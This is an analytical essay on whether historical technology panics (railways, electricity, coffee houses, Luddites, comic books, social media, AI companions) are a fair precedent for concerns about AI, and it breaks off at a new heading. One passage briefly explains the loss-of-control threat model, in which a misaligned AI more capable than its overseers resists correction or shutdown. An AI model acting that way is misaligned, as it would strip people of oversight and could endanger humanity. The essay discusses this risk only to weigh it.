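# Historical technology panics as precedents for weighing concerns about AI

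## The argument from past panics

Over the past two centuries, clergymen, doctors, newspapers and politicians have warned against cheap novels, recorded music, the cinema, radio, comic books and television. Few people today share those fears. Some people who doubt warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) argue that earlier alarms about technology were mostly wrong, so present alarms about AI deserve less belief. This is the argument from past panics, and those who make it often advise governments to wait before regulating.

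The shortest version of the argument is that kings and queens once feared coffee houses would breed revolution, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too. Scott Alexander criticises this comparison on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He says he usually hears the argument made with overpopulation or global cooling instead of coffee, and he replies that other worries came true.

James A. Lewis gives a longer list in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He calls AI "the latest in a series of panics" and holds that all of them proved wrong. In 1964 the New Republic announced an age of famine, and an age of obesity followed. In the early 1970s writers thought that the earth could not sustain 4 billion people, and it now has 8 billion. Lewis also includes a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic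 would kill tens of millions in a short time, because Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. This last example is odd because a pandemic did arrive soon after the warning, which was wrong only if judged by the death toll alone.

Grady and Castro, in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), take their cases from the arts: printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. They conclude that policymakers should "hit pause" on new laws aimed at generative AI (systems that produce text, images or music from a user's prompt). The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar argument that year in an essay for his venture capital firm, a16z, writing that every technology that matters has set off a moral panic.

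These writers differ in how much they claim. Lewis says that the people who warn of an existential threat from AI are wrong. In a passage that bakingpixel's *a16z* (2023) reposts, Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and Grady and Castro allow that some past concerns were legitimate. The more careful version of the argument is therefore about odds, and it is much harder to dismiss than the coffee comparison. On this version, most alarms of this sort have come to little, so a new one starts with a low chance of being right and needs good evidence to overcome that.

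### Two forms of the argument

All of the writers above make a track-record argument. They reason that people have sounded many alarms about technology and few of the feared harms arrived, so the alarm about AI is probably mistaken too.

People who use the movement form of the argument say that eminent scientists have backed a bad cause before, so the eminence of those who now warn about AI cannot settle whether they are right. Their chief example is eugenics, the movement to change human heredity by controlling who has children, which leading scientists supported and which did great harm.

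The movement form of the argument criticizes reliance on eminence, and many people do rely on it when judging concerns about AI. In ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism*, David Moschella writes that when well-known AI researchers signed a statement about extinction in 2023, his first thought was that "they must be seeing something that I don't". He then listened to several signatories explain themselves, heard only familiar fears, and was unconvinced. A reader without the time or training to do the same has little to go on except the signatories' reputations, which should count for less if eugenics is a fair comparison.

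A person can accept one form and reject the other. The track-record form depends on how often past alarms came true. The movement form depends on how often causes with broad scientific support have turned out to be mistaken, and on how closely concern about AI resembles eugenics. The two forms also involve different harms. People who heed a false alarm about a new medium mostly waste effort or delay something useful. With eugenics, the damage came from carrying out the proposed remedy.

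### The warnings it is aimed at

The term "AI risk" covers several largely unrelated claims. Andreessen lists five, from AI killing everyone to AI taking all the jobs, and Moschella counts at least a dozen. Four broad kinds matter most here: lost jobs, harm to minds and children, misuse by criminals or hostile states, and loss of human control, which in the worst case ends in extinction. A precedent for one kind may not be relevant to another.

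Past panics are the closest precedent for AI concerns when the concern is jobs, because past and present warnings describe the same harm and two centuries have supplied many cases to examine. Lewis traces the fear that machines will destroy employment back to the Luddites of the early nineteenth century, and says that each time automation removed some jobs and created more. The dispute continues. In May 2026 Yann LeCun, the former head of AI at Meta, called warnings of a jobs apocalypse "extremely destructive", as Fortune (2026) reported. He argued from motive rather than history, telling people not to listen to chief executives, who have an interest in talking up the power of what they sell.

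Fears that chatbots will harm children or dull people's minds also have close precedents in the alarms over novels, radio and television. But even Grady and Castro, who think the panic over AI distracts from "actual rather than imagined risks", count some misuse among those actual risks, including deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio) and other cybersecurity threats.

The extinction claim concerns AI systems that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work, which several companies are trying to build. Developers train these systems on data instead of programming their behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet reliably check what aims a trained system will pursue. If a system's aims conflicted with human interests and it was more capable than the people overseeing it, they might be unable to correct it or shut it down. Humanity could then die out or permanently lose control of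 its future. The term "existential risk" covers both outcomes, since it means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The people who make this claim include some who build the technology. The statement that troubled Moschella is a single sentence in which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it. More than 25,000 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed another letter in 2023 to call for a pause in AI development. Grady and Castro quote its question about whether to develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

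Alarms over novels and jazz records are weak precedents for the extinction claim. Critics of dime novels predicted delinquency and suicide, so their being wrong is little evidence about extinction. Predictions of famine, exhausted resources or nuclear war are closer precedents, but Lewis makes an exception for nuclear war, which he accepts posed a real existential threat. So in at least one of the closest precedents, the danger was real by the sceptic's own account, and the catastrophe has not happened.

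### What a moral panic is

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term "moral panic" its modern sense in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of Britain's reaction to the mods and the rockers, two youth subcultures of the 1960s. The two groups did fight at seaside resorts, but Cohen argued that their fights were no worse than the brawls other young people had been having for years, and that newspapers, police and politicians treated them as a threat to the country.

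In Cohen's account, a panic begins when some condition, episode or group "emerges to become defined as a threat to societal values and interests". The mass media present it in simple, symbolic terms, and public anxiety grows. Editors, religious leaders, politicians and experts offer diagnoses and remedies. Finally the condition disappears, fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. Popular retellings tend to omit this last possibility.

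Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned the idea into a checklist in 1994, with five criteria:

- Concern: people worry more than before about a group or practice, and polls, press coverage or lobbying show it.
- Hostility: they come to see those responsible as enemies of respectable society.
- Consensus: a good part of society, or of some section of it, agrees that the threat is real and serious.
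- Disproportionality: the concern exceeds what the objective harm would justify.
- Volatility: the alarm rises quickly and tends to fade as quickly.

A moral panic is a wave of public alarm, out of proportion to the threat, about a group, practice or thing that people see as a danger to society. Disproportion is the most important part of this definition. A technology panic is a moral panic about a new technology.

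Concern about AI fits some parts of this pattern better than others. Sociologists have long noticed that moral panics tend to centre on people other than those who raise the alarm. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, notes that the supposed victims are usually children, women or immigrants, and that the critics and journalists seem immune to the harm they describe. Worry about teenagers and chatbots matches that description. The extinction claim does not, because the people who make it count themselves among the victims. On volatility, Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) still lists AI among the things people fear today, three years after Andreessen's essay, but alarm over the cinema lasted longer than that, so the persistence of concern about AI doesn't show much yet.

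### Orben's cycle

The psychologist Amy Orben set out to study how social media affect young people. Jason Feifer writes in Future that, while working on her doctoral thesis, she came across a 1941 article on radio by Mary Preston, an American paediatrician. Preston had studied hundreds of children and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Orben felt that she was reading the debate about social media, eighty years early. She named this recurring pattern of alarm after Sisyphus, whom the gods of Greek myth condemned to roll the same boulder up a hill for ever, and divided it into four stages.

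Orben calls the first stage "panic creation". A technology spreads fast, and people assume that it drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. Orben cites a survey in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People then link the technology to a problem that already worries them, such as teenage violence or depression.

The next step is political outsourcing. Politicians gain by standing up to an industry on behalf of children, and a panic lets them avoid harder subjects such as inequality. But they seldom know what to do, so they fund scientists to find out.

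The scientists then start with the crudest question, whether the new device harms all children alike, because they have no theory that carries over from one technology to the next. Over some years they learn that effects vary with the child, the content and how the child uses the device. By then a newer device has arrived, and other researchers start again with the same crude question.

In the last stage, the evidence comes too late to guide policy and a new panic begins. Orben says that research did not calm the public in any of her cases, and that society moved on to the next technology instead. This limits the cases' use as a track record, because people can drop a fear without anyone having tested it and found it false.

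Orben's definition of a technology panic is also looser than the sociologists'. She means a time when the general population worries intensely about a technology, whether or not the worry is excessive. She does not conclude that governments should wait. She draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are plain, society has built so much around it that controlling it is difficult, expensive and slow. Orben thinks a general rule of precaution would go too far and hold back useful inventions, but she also thinks proof will never arrive in time, so policy on new technology may always be something of a gamble. With J. Nathan Matias, she has since argued, according to the University of Cambridge, that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account.

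### Grady and Castro's cycle

Grady and Castro also describe four stages, and in their telling the alarm is a mistake from the start.

During Trusting Beginnings, only inventors and specialists know the technology, and fear is low. Critics then begin to warn of harms they cannot yet observe. Grady and Castro give the example of the campaign group AccessNow, which claimed that Microsoft had trained Vall-E, a speech generator, by secretly listening to users of its Teams software. Microsoft had used a public audio collection. The stage ends at what Grady and Castro call the point of panic. In Rising Panic, politicians, journalists and threatened industries repeat and amplify the fears until they reach a "height of hysteria". Deflating Fears begins as the public uses the technology and sees its merits. In Moving On, people laugh at the old fears and the critics have found a new target. In 2023,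 Grady and Castro placed generative AI in Rising Panic.

People who argue from past panics cite recorded sound as an example. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa warned that recordings would ruin the art of singing. In the 1920s headlines blamed jazz for suicides and murders. The American musicians' union fought the playing of records on air, and in 1942 it banned its members from making them. By then recordings filled 55.9% of music airtime on American radio stations, and in one poll 73% of Americans wanted legal action against the union. The fears about recordings and jazz then subsided.

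They subsided, however, after a settlement in which the union gave up its ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro describe Sousa's complaint about composers' rights as legitimate, and they acknowledge that society and markets often adapted to reduce the risks of a new medium. So even in a case chosen to illustrate a panic, some of the complaints had substance, and some of the trouble ended because people acted to address it.

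Their account of motives deserves weight. They name elites, older industries, professional critics and the news media as the forces that keep panics going, and note that a nonprofit founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of the extinction claim, received nearly $15 million in grants from one funder between 2016 and 2020. If some people profit from alarm, others will hear alarms even when nothing is wrong. The same reasoning applies to people who offer reassurance, such as Andreessen, who invests in technology companies. A motive on either side is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

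Grady and Castro make a stronger argument about novelty. People who raise an alarm usually respond to the historical record by saying that this time is different. Newspapers once accused bicycles of driving people insane, yet the technology critic Tristan Harris once said that nobody got upset when bicycles appeared. If people say "this time is different" about every technology, the phrase is weak evidence by itself, and anyone who says it about AI should give specific reasons.

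The advice to hold off legislating until the final stage is harder to defend. A government can recognise that stage once the fears have faded and the technology has proved tolerable. Before then, it cannot know whether the fears are a panic that will fade or a warning that will come true. Waiting carries little risk when harms are slow and reversible, as with dime novels, but if a harm is sudden or permanent, the final stage may never come.

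### What the models cannot settle

Both cycles describe how alarm spreads through the press, politicians who see an advantage, and experts who offer remedies. Justified alarm spreads through the same channels. In the 1980s British medical sociologists held a meeting titled "AIDS: The Latest Moral Panic". They had grounds for the title, because newspapers wrote of a "gay plague" and gay men faced public hostility. But AIDS was also a lethal epidemic that went on to kill people in enormous numbers, and even a close study of the headlines would not have revealed that danger.

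Concern counts as a moral panic only if it exceeds the danger, so applying the term requires an estimate of the danger. Someone who calls the fear of AI a moral panic, and then infers from this that AI is not very dangerous, is assuming the conclusion.

A sceptic can avoid the circularity by picking out past alarms by their outward features (a new technology, lurid headlines, critics with a stake in the matter) rather than by whether they were disproportionate. The sceptic can then argue that most such alarms proved empty and that the alarm about AI has the same features. The psychology paper *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* (2023) offers some support, with evidence that people worry less about a new technology's effect on the young once they have personal experience of it. If unfamiliarity causes alarm whether or not a danger exists, alarm alone is weak evidence of danger. According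 to the same study, though, this need not allay fears about any particular technology. Unfamiliarity also explains parents' worries better than those of Hinton or Altman, who have long experience with AI.

*When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) makes a modest version of the claim. It cites a series of privacy scares, from early portable cameras to drones, that faded as people grew used to the devices, and infers that at least some current concerns about AI may also fade. The pattern cannot show which ones.

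### Terms for counting past alarms

An argument based on how often past alarms proved unfounded depends on counting cases, which requires four terms. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the chances of an outcome in a new case. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. A prevented disaster is a harm that did not happen only because people acted on the warning.

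A false alarm and a prevented disaster can look alike in hindsight, since in both cases people gave a warning and the harm never came. Suppose a historian collects 20 alarms. The harm arrived in 4 cases, and in another 4 it was coming but people stopped it. The danger was therefore real in 8 of the 20 cases, or 40%, and the other 12 alarms were false. Counting only the cases where the harm arrived gives a rate of 20%, but the 40% rate is the relevant one for deciding whether to take a new warning seriously.

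The choice of reference class can change the figure just as much. Concerns about AI could be compared with fears about new media, predictions of mass unemployment or scientists' warnings of global catastrophe, and there is no reason to expect the same base rate in each. The figure also depends on how people gather cases. Andreessen relies on the Pessimists Archive, a website that documents past panics over technology. Such a collection can prove that groundless alarms are common, but it cannot provide a base rate, because nobody looked for the alarms that turned out to be right.

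## Checking what was feared and by whom

People who cite old alarms seldom look up what the alarms were. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo, explaining in 2024 why the existential risk from AI did not worry her, said that people had at some point considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Anyone can test a claim like that by asking four questions about the episode:

1. What harm did people predict, and how large was it?
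2. Who predicted it?
3. What evidence did they have?
4. What happened, and what had people done about the warning by then?

The size of the feared harm matters because, as with the dime novels, a small fear that proved unfounded is little evidence about a large one. The source of the warning matters because forecasters differ in how well they know the subject and whether they have something to sell. Their evidence matters because people can be right by luck. An account of what happened next has to include what people did in response, since a prevented disaster and a false alarm look alike afterwards.

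In 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists overwhelmingly rejected the idea because cosmic rays with more energy than the collider's collisions have struck the earth for billions of years without destroying it. The collider started up, and no such disaster followed. AI researchers have reached no similar agreement. Some of the most cited claim that AI could cause human extinction, while others dismiss the idea.

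### Railways

Critics of the early railways predicted many kinds of harm, but nobody seems to have found a serious prediction that trains would end the world. Historians of the period describe fears of accidents, injury and madness.

The fear of railway accidents was well founded. Opponents of Germany's first steam railway, which opened between Nuremberg and Fürth in 1835, expected trains to collide where tracks crossed, according to *The Fiftieth Anniversary Of The Opening Of The First German Steam Railroad*. Morris's *Cured by a collision* notes that people died on Britain's railways in every year from 1840 to 1900. There were 15 fatal accidents in 1873, and 80 people died the following year. Newspapers complained about the accidents for decades, but the railways made little progress on safety until after the turn of the century.

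Some passengers walked away from train crashes apparently unhurt and fell ill days or weeks later, with nightmares, tremors, paralysis or loss of memory. Grant's *The rise and fall of railway spine* describes how doctors argued over the cause. In 1866 the London surgeon John Eric Erichsen blamed invisible damage to the spinal cord, comparing the nervous system to a magnet that loses its force when struck with a hammer. No doctor could examine the spinal cord of a living patient, so nobody could prove him wrong, and American courts relied on his book in compensation cases. Herbert Page, a surgeon employed by a railway company, argued in 1885 that fright alone could produce the symptoms. He described a railway worker who collapsed because he thought a train had run over his foot, when it had only taken the heel off his boot. In the 1890s the American neurologist Francis Dercum examined the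 brains and spinal cords of two dead patients under a microscope and found nothing to support Erichsen.

Erichsen was therefore wrong about the cause, but his patients really were ill, and historians often treat railway spine as a precursor of shell shock and post-traumatic stress disorder. Page's theory was better, even though he had an obvious interest in doubting such patients because his employer had to pay them compensation.

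Newspapers also warned of madmen on trains. Milne-Smith (2016), in *On the trail of madness*, found that such stories ran in the British press for two decades around the middle of the century and then seemed to vanish. She writes that, to believe the papers, "lunatics were haunting every rail car in Britain". She calls episodes like this micro media panics, in which small incidents become headline news because they touch a wider anxiety.

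Passengers had some reason to be nervous. Most carriages were unlit and had no aisles, according to History Facts' *People thought trains would cause “railway madmen”*, so someone shut in with a dangerous stranger could not leave until the train stopped. In 1864 Franz Müller murdered the banker Thomas Briggs in a first-class compartment in London. Müller was a thief, not a lunatic, but the danger to the passenger was the same. In 1868 Parliament required trains on longer runs to give passengers a way to alert the guard.

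The medical theory that rail travel itself caused insanity had much less support. The London history site ianVisits quotes the psychiatrist Henry Maudsley, who speculated in 1867 that mental disorder ought to increase as minds grew more complex, but the quoted sentence does not mention trains.

### Quotations that nobody can trace

The best-known medical warning against railways may never have existed. As the story goes, in about 1835 the Royal Bavarian medical college advised the state to ban steam travel because the speed would give passengers *delirium furiosum*, a raving madness. The college reportedly added that even onlookers could catch it, so the state should at least put up six-foot fences on both sides of the track.

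*Expertise Lost* (Joerges, 1994) traces how the story of the Bavarian report spread. The Prussian historian Heinrich von Treitschke told it to ridicule the southern German states, later historians cited him and then one another, and Adolf Hitler used it in *Mein Kampf* to sneer at experts. The historian Franz Feldhaus questioned it in 1920. Researchers then searched the Bavarian archives but did not find the report, and the transport archive in Nuremberg concluded that it had never existed. A volume for the railway's anniversary in 1985 suggests that the story began with a barber who told people that steam and speed would make them ill. Joerges wrote his article partly as a joke about academic professions, but he takes the account of the failed searches from earlier historians. Despite those searches, Gizmodo has quoted the Bavarian report as a real study.

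Another popular story is that Victorians thought a woman's uterus would fly out of her body if she travelled at fifty miles an hour. Mental Floss took this from an interview with a modern anthropologist, Genevieve Bell, not from a Victorian doctor. In *Women Traveling at 60mph Will See Their Uterus Fly Out?*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, one poster reports that the best available citation concerns only menstruation, and leans towards calling the story an urban legend. A message board is weak evidence, but those who repeat the story are responsible for providing a source.

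People were embellishing such stories in the nineteenth century too. Dionysius Lardner, a popular science writer, said in a book on the steam engine that steamships had little hope of succeeding on the Atlantic route. The Spectator observed in 1853 that once Samuel Cunard's liners were crossing regularly, critics revived the remark every so often to embarrass him. Lardner protested, and at one point claimed to have meant only that the ships could not make a profit. Scientific American's *Scientific Men Misrepresented* quotes a Colonel Benton, who told a version in which an unnamed scientist wrote a whole book to prove the crossing impossible, and a steamer came across just as the book was published. In any case, Lardner does not belong in a list of panics, because he underestimated a technology and did not warn that it would hurt anyone.

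These errors matter for the comparison with AI because sceptics need cases in which qualified people raised a false alarm. The Bavarian college's supposed warning would be an ideal case, but nobody can show that the college gave one.

### Electricity

On 11 October 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street. The low-voltage line he was working on should have been harmless, but it had come into contact with a lighting cable. His body hung in the wires for most of an hour while a crowd watched. Other people had died in similar accidents, and New Yorkers accused the lighting companies of putting profit before safety and wanted the wires underground. The city began to cut down dangerous lines that winter, and the companies moved their cables below the street.

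A magazine cover of that year drew the wires as a deadly monster. People feared the cables because they were badly insulated and were causing deaths, and got them removed. The cover still circulates online as a joke about people who were afraid of electricity. No one appears to have found a credible prediction from the period that electricity would destroy the world.

Thomas Edison ran a more self-interested campaign. He had invested in direct current, while his rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current. From 1888, Edison and his allies told the public that Westinghouse's system was deadly. With Edison's help, the engineer Harold Brown electrocuted dogs, calves and a horse in front of reporters. Edison's side also encouraged New York State to use alternating current for its new electric chair.

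Topsy, an elephant who often appears in popular accounts of Edison's campaign against alternating current, was electrocuted at Coney Island in 1903, a decade after alternating current had won. Historians have found no sign that Edison was involved, although a film company that bore his name recorded the event. Westinghouse lit the Chicago world's fair with alternating current in 1893, and by 1896 alternating current from Niagara Falls was reaching Buffalo, so it is also hard to believe some writers' claim that Edison's campaign held the technology back for fifty years.

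Edison seems to have believed what he said, and high-voltage alternating current did kill people. He was wrong to think that engineers could not make it safe enough for ordinary use. His example supports the sceptics' suspicion of motives, but he was attacking a competitor's product, while the heads of AI companies who warn about extinction are talking about their own products as well.

### Coffee houses

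Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI doom to fears of coffee, as the blogger algon33 notes in a 2025 essay, *The Doomers Were Right*. Rulers did try to close coffee houses, but they worried much more about the conversation there than about the coffee.

The Ottoman sultan Murad IV shut the coffee houses of Istanbul in 1633. Soldiers had deposed and killed his half-brother eleven years earlier, and soldiers were among the people who gathered to talk in the coffee houses. In December 1675 Charles II of England ordered the country's coffee houses to close, saying that idle and disaffected people met there and spread false reports about his government. The owners and their customers protested, and he backed down within days, before the order took effect. There may also have been a medical scare. In a 1674 pamphlet, the wives of London complain that coffee has made their husbands impotent, though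 historians generally read it as satire.

Algon33 argues that the rulers were right, because coffee houses bred revolution. The essay offers no evidence, but some exists. A few years after Charles gave way, the opposition trying to keep his brother James off the throne met and shared pamphlets in coffee houses. On 12 July 1789, the journalist Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside the Café de Foy, and two days later Parisians stormed the Bastille.

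Such cases show that rebels used coffee houses, but not that there would have been fewer rebels without them, since people also plotted in taverns and read pamphlets at home. England had fought a civil war and executed a king in the 1640s, when it had hardly any coffee houses. The rulers were right about where opposition would gather but probably overestimated how much coffee houses contributed to it. The harm they feared was to themselves. Their fear now seems silly mainly because most people today would call a free press and open political argument benefits.

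### The Luddites

The Luddites, named after their invented leader, Ned Ludd, were textile workers who broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who began the movement, had worked on machines all their lives, though "Luddite" now means anyone who dislikes technology. They objected to employers who used wide frames to make cheap stockings that fell apart, hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship, and cut pay rates. In what the historian Eric Hobsbawm called "collective bargaining by riot", they broke those employers' frames and often spared the rest.

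The dispute in Yorkshire was more directly about new machines. The croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked shearing frames, which required far less skill to do the same work. The government sent some 12,000 troops, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men the following January.

The Luddites predicted that employers would use machinery to ruin their trades. They based this on their own pay, which made them better informed than most people who raise alarms, and they were largely right about their own trades. The cropping trade almost disappeared within a generation. Framework knitters stayed notoriously poor into the 1840s. The earnings of handloom weavers, some of whom joined the attacks in Lancashire, fell by more than half in the first decades of the nineteenth century. Machines were only part of the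 reason, since war had disrupted trade and too many people had taken up weaving.

In a 2009 article on what he calls Engels' pause, the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Owners of capital took most of the gain. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Gregory Clark, who uses different price data, thinks wages began to climb earlier, so the length of the pause is in dispute.

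On Allen's figures, both sides of the current argument about jobs can cite the Luddites as support. The machines made later generations much richer, and there was no lasting mass unemployment. But a weaver who was 20 in 1811 was 49 in 1840 and had spent most of his working life waiting for the benefits. Lewis's remark that automation always created more jobs than it removed is about the total number of jobs, while the Luddites were talking about their own jobs.

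The later gains also might not happen again. A reader commenting on an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, argues that displaced workers recovered because new industries needed them and because the gains eventually spread. If AI can also do the work in the new industries, the commenter says, the pause might become permanent. This is conjecture, but it identifies the conditions that anyone who cites the nineteenth century as reassurance should check.

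### Comic books

Fredric Wertham was a respected New York psychiatrist who ran a clinic for poor patients in Harlem. In *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954) he claimed that crime and horror comics helped make children delinquent, and that spring he told a Senate subcommittee the same thing. Comics publishers adopted a self-censorship code in the autumn, and several soon went out of business.

Wertham's evidence was a collection of cases from his practice. It was weak because nearly all American children read comics at the time, so delinquent children could be expected to read them too. He also reported the cases dishonestly. Carol Tilley, a historian of comics and libraries, compared the book with his notes after the Library of Congress opened his papers in 2010. She found that he had changed and combined cases and left out whatever did not suit him. To show that Batman and Robin encouraged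 homosexuality, which he regarded as a disorder, he merged two teenage partners into one boy and omitted their statement that they preferred Tarzan and the Sub-Mariner. He blamed comics for a girl's troubles without mentioning that she belonged to a gang.

Recorded youth crime in the United States kept rising in the 1960s, after the code had cleaned up the comics, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that comics were an important cause. This case supports the sceptics better than any other here. An expert with good credentials raised an alarm using evidence that was partly made up, legislators listened, and an industry suffered. Nobody discovered the fabrication for more than half a century, because nobody else could see the expert's notes.

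### Screens and social media

Psychologists, as well as parents and politicians, have warned that smartphones and social media would cause depression, anxiety and lower well-being among teenagers. The evidence is public, but researchers still disagree.

Amy Orben, who described the cycle of technology panics, and Andrew Przybylski published the best-known reply in 2019. They used three surveys with a total of 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, depending on which questions they use to measure well-being and which features of a child's background they adjust for, and these choices can produce a large effect or none. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran many of these analyses and looked at the whole range of results. Teenagers who used more digital technology reported slightly lower well-being, but technology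 use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being between them. The negative association with well-being was nearly as strong for regularly eating potatoes and stronger for wearing glasses.

The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and their colleagues object that this figure combines social media with television and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, they find a correlation of roughly 0.15 to 0.2, which would explain 2% to 4% of the variation. They add that effects of this size can matter a lot when almost every teenager is exposed.

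None of these correlations proves that screens cause unhappiness, because unhappiness may also lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones. A small average association also doesn't rule out serious harm to a few. Orben and her colleagues later found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged about 11 to 13 and boys aged about 14 to 15. People who list social media among the past panics are therefore including a case that researchers haven't settled.

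### AI companions

The same dispute has resumed over AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends, partners or confidants. Some people warn that teenagers will come to depend on them, withdraw from other people and, in the worst cases, harm themselves.

Many people do use chatbots this way. The Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) describes a survey of 750 people in Britain. Nearly one in 20 said they relied on AI for emotional support, and about one in five had at least once taken a chatbot's relationship advice over that of a therapist or trusted friend. The Pew Research Center reported in early 2026 that 12% of American teenagers had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice.

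Some of the evidence of harm comes from individual cases. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, killed himself in 2024 shortly after an exchange with an AI companion on Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. Unlike Wertham's patients, Setzer left messages that other people could read. A case like his can show that a product can contribute to a death, but not how often that happens or whether teenagers who use companions are worse off on average.

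The Bennett School post cites joint research by MIT and OpenAI, which covered more than 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and socialised less. The finding about loneliness came from a four-week trial with about a thousand adults. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. Loneliness may therefore have led to heavier use rather than the reverse, and the data on screens have the same problem. The results for adults also may not apply to teenagers.

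AI companions may also have benefits. Some research finds that they ease anxiety in the short term. The UK Council for Psychotherapy has argued for publicly funded companions, at a time when 16,522 people in England have waited more than 18 months for mental health treatment. In a study of Americans aged 12 to 21, published in late 2025, about one in eight had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and more than nine in ten of those said it had helped. These were the users' own judgments, though, and people often like things that are bad for them.

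Lawmakers have acted faster on companion chatbots than they did on earlier media. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring companies that operate these chatbots to have procedures for preventing suicide and to tell users they are talking to a machine. The governor vetoed a stricter bill, saying the state could not prepare young people for AI by keeping them away from it. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 the following month. If the feared harms don't appear, researchers will have trouble telling whether the warning was false or the precautions worked.

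### Collections of foolish fears

Most people learn about these episodes from lists. In *Fears of Generative AI Reminiscent of Past Moral Panics*, Magid (2024) starts with the one-sentence statement on extinction and compares it to fears of writing, the printing press, sewing machines, telephones, cameras and trains. He accepts that AI has real risks, and worries that exaggerated ones will distract people from them. When he sums up what the old fears had in common, he mentions harm to children, bodies, morals, privacy, minds, jobs and relationships, but not extinction.

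The list also leaves out much of the context. Magid writes that the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner thought reading could be "confusing and harmful". According to the historian Ann Blair, Gessner used those words about the abundance of books, in the preface to a vast bibliography he had compiled to help readers with that problem. Magid also includes the fear that the Kodak camera would end privacy. People took that fear seriously and acted on it. In 1890, two years after the camera went on sale, the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis cited instant photography in an article that helped create American privacy law.

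The Pessimists Archive cannot supply a base rate, because cuttings that look absurd today are the most likely to end up in such a collection. It also gives a cranky letter to the editor the same weight as the considered view of a profession.

### Losses that later generations do not count

*The Doomers Were Right*, by algon33, argues instead that the changes in the usual examples happened much as critics expected, and that the critics' descendants simply do not mind. Critics said that writing would weaken memory, and few people can now recite an epic poem. They also said that machines would put textile workers out of work and that easier divorce would lead to more divorces, and both happened.

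The essay is too generous in places. In it, algon33 asserts without evidence that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. The essay also gives credit for predictions that were right in direction but so exaggerated that they were poor forecasts, although algon33 admits that people who expected coffee houses to destroy society got only some of the destruction they expected.

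But the central point holds, and it affects how one answers the fourth question. We can check whether a predicted change happened, but whether it was harmful depends on values that the change itself may have altered. Magid's list includes the fear that sewing machines would make women economically independent and upset family life. Women did become more independent and family life did change, although the sewing machine can only have played a small part. People who call that fear mistaken usually mean that they approve of the result. Another commenter on the Transformer article makes the related point that people accept older technologies because they grew up with them, not because anyone ever decided they were a good idea.

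If a generation grows up confiding in chatbots, it may see nothing wrong with that, but its contentment will not prove that the warnings about AI companions were false. This point helps critics of AI companions more than those who fear extinction, because extinction would leave no later generation to come to accept it.

| Episode | Harm predicted, and its size | Who warned | Their evidence | What happened |
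|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Crashes, nervous illness and madness among passengers | Opponents of the lines, doctors, newspapers | Real accidents and patients; anecdotes about madmen; one report that nobody can find | Many crashes and real trauma; no sign that speed caused insanity; safety improved slowly |
| Electricity in New York | Deaths from overhead wires and alternating current | The public, newspapers, Edison | Several deaths in the street; staged killings of animals | The city removed dangerous wires; engineers made alternating current safe enough for homes |
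| Coffee houses | Sedition against the ruler | Kings and sultans | Reports of political talk | Opponents and some revolutionaries did meet there; their effect on events is uncertain |
| The Luddites, 1811–1816 | Ruin of particular skilled trades | The workers themselves | Their own falling pay | Severe losses for many of them; large gains for later generations |
| Comic books | Juvenile delinquency | Fredric Wertham, then senators | Clinical cases, some of them altered | No good evidence of the harm; the industry censored itself |
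| Screens and social media | Depression and lower well-being among teenagers | Psychologists, parents, politicians | Large surveys with small average correlations | Unresolved; the harm may fall on particular groups and ages |
| AI companions | Dependence, isolation and self-harm | Parents, campaigners, some researchers | Individual deaths; correlations with loneliness | Too early to say; California and one large company have already acted |

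## Scientists' catastrophe warnings that failed

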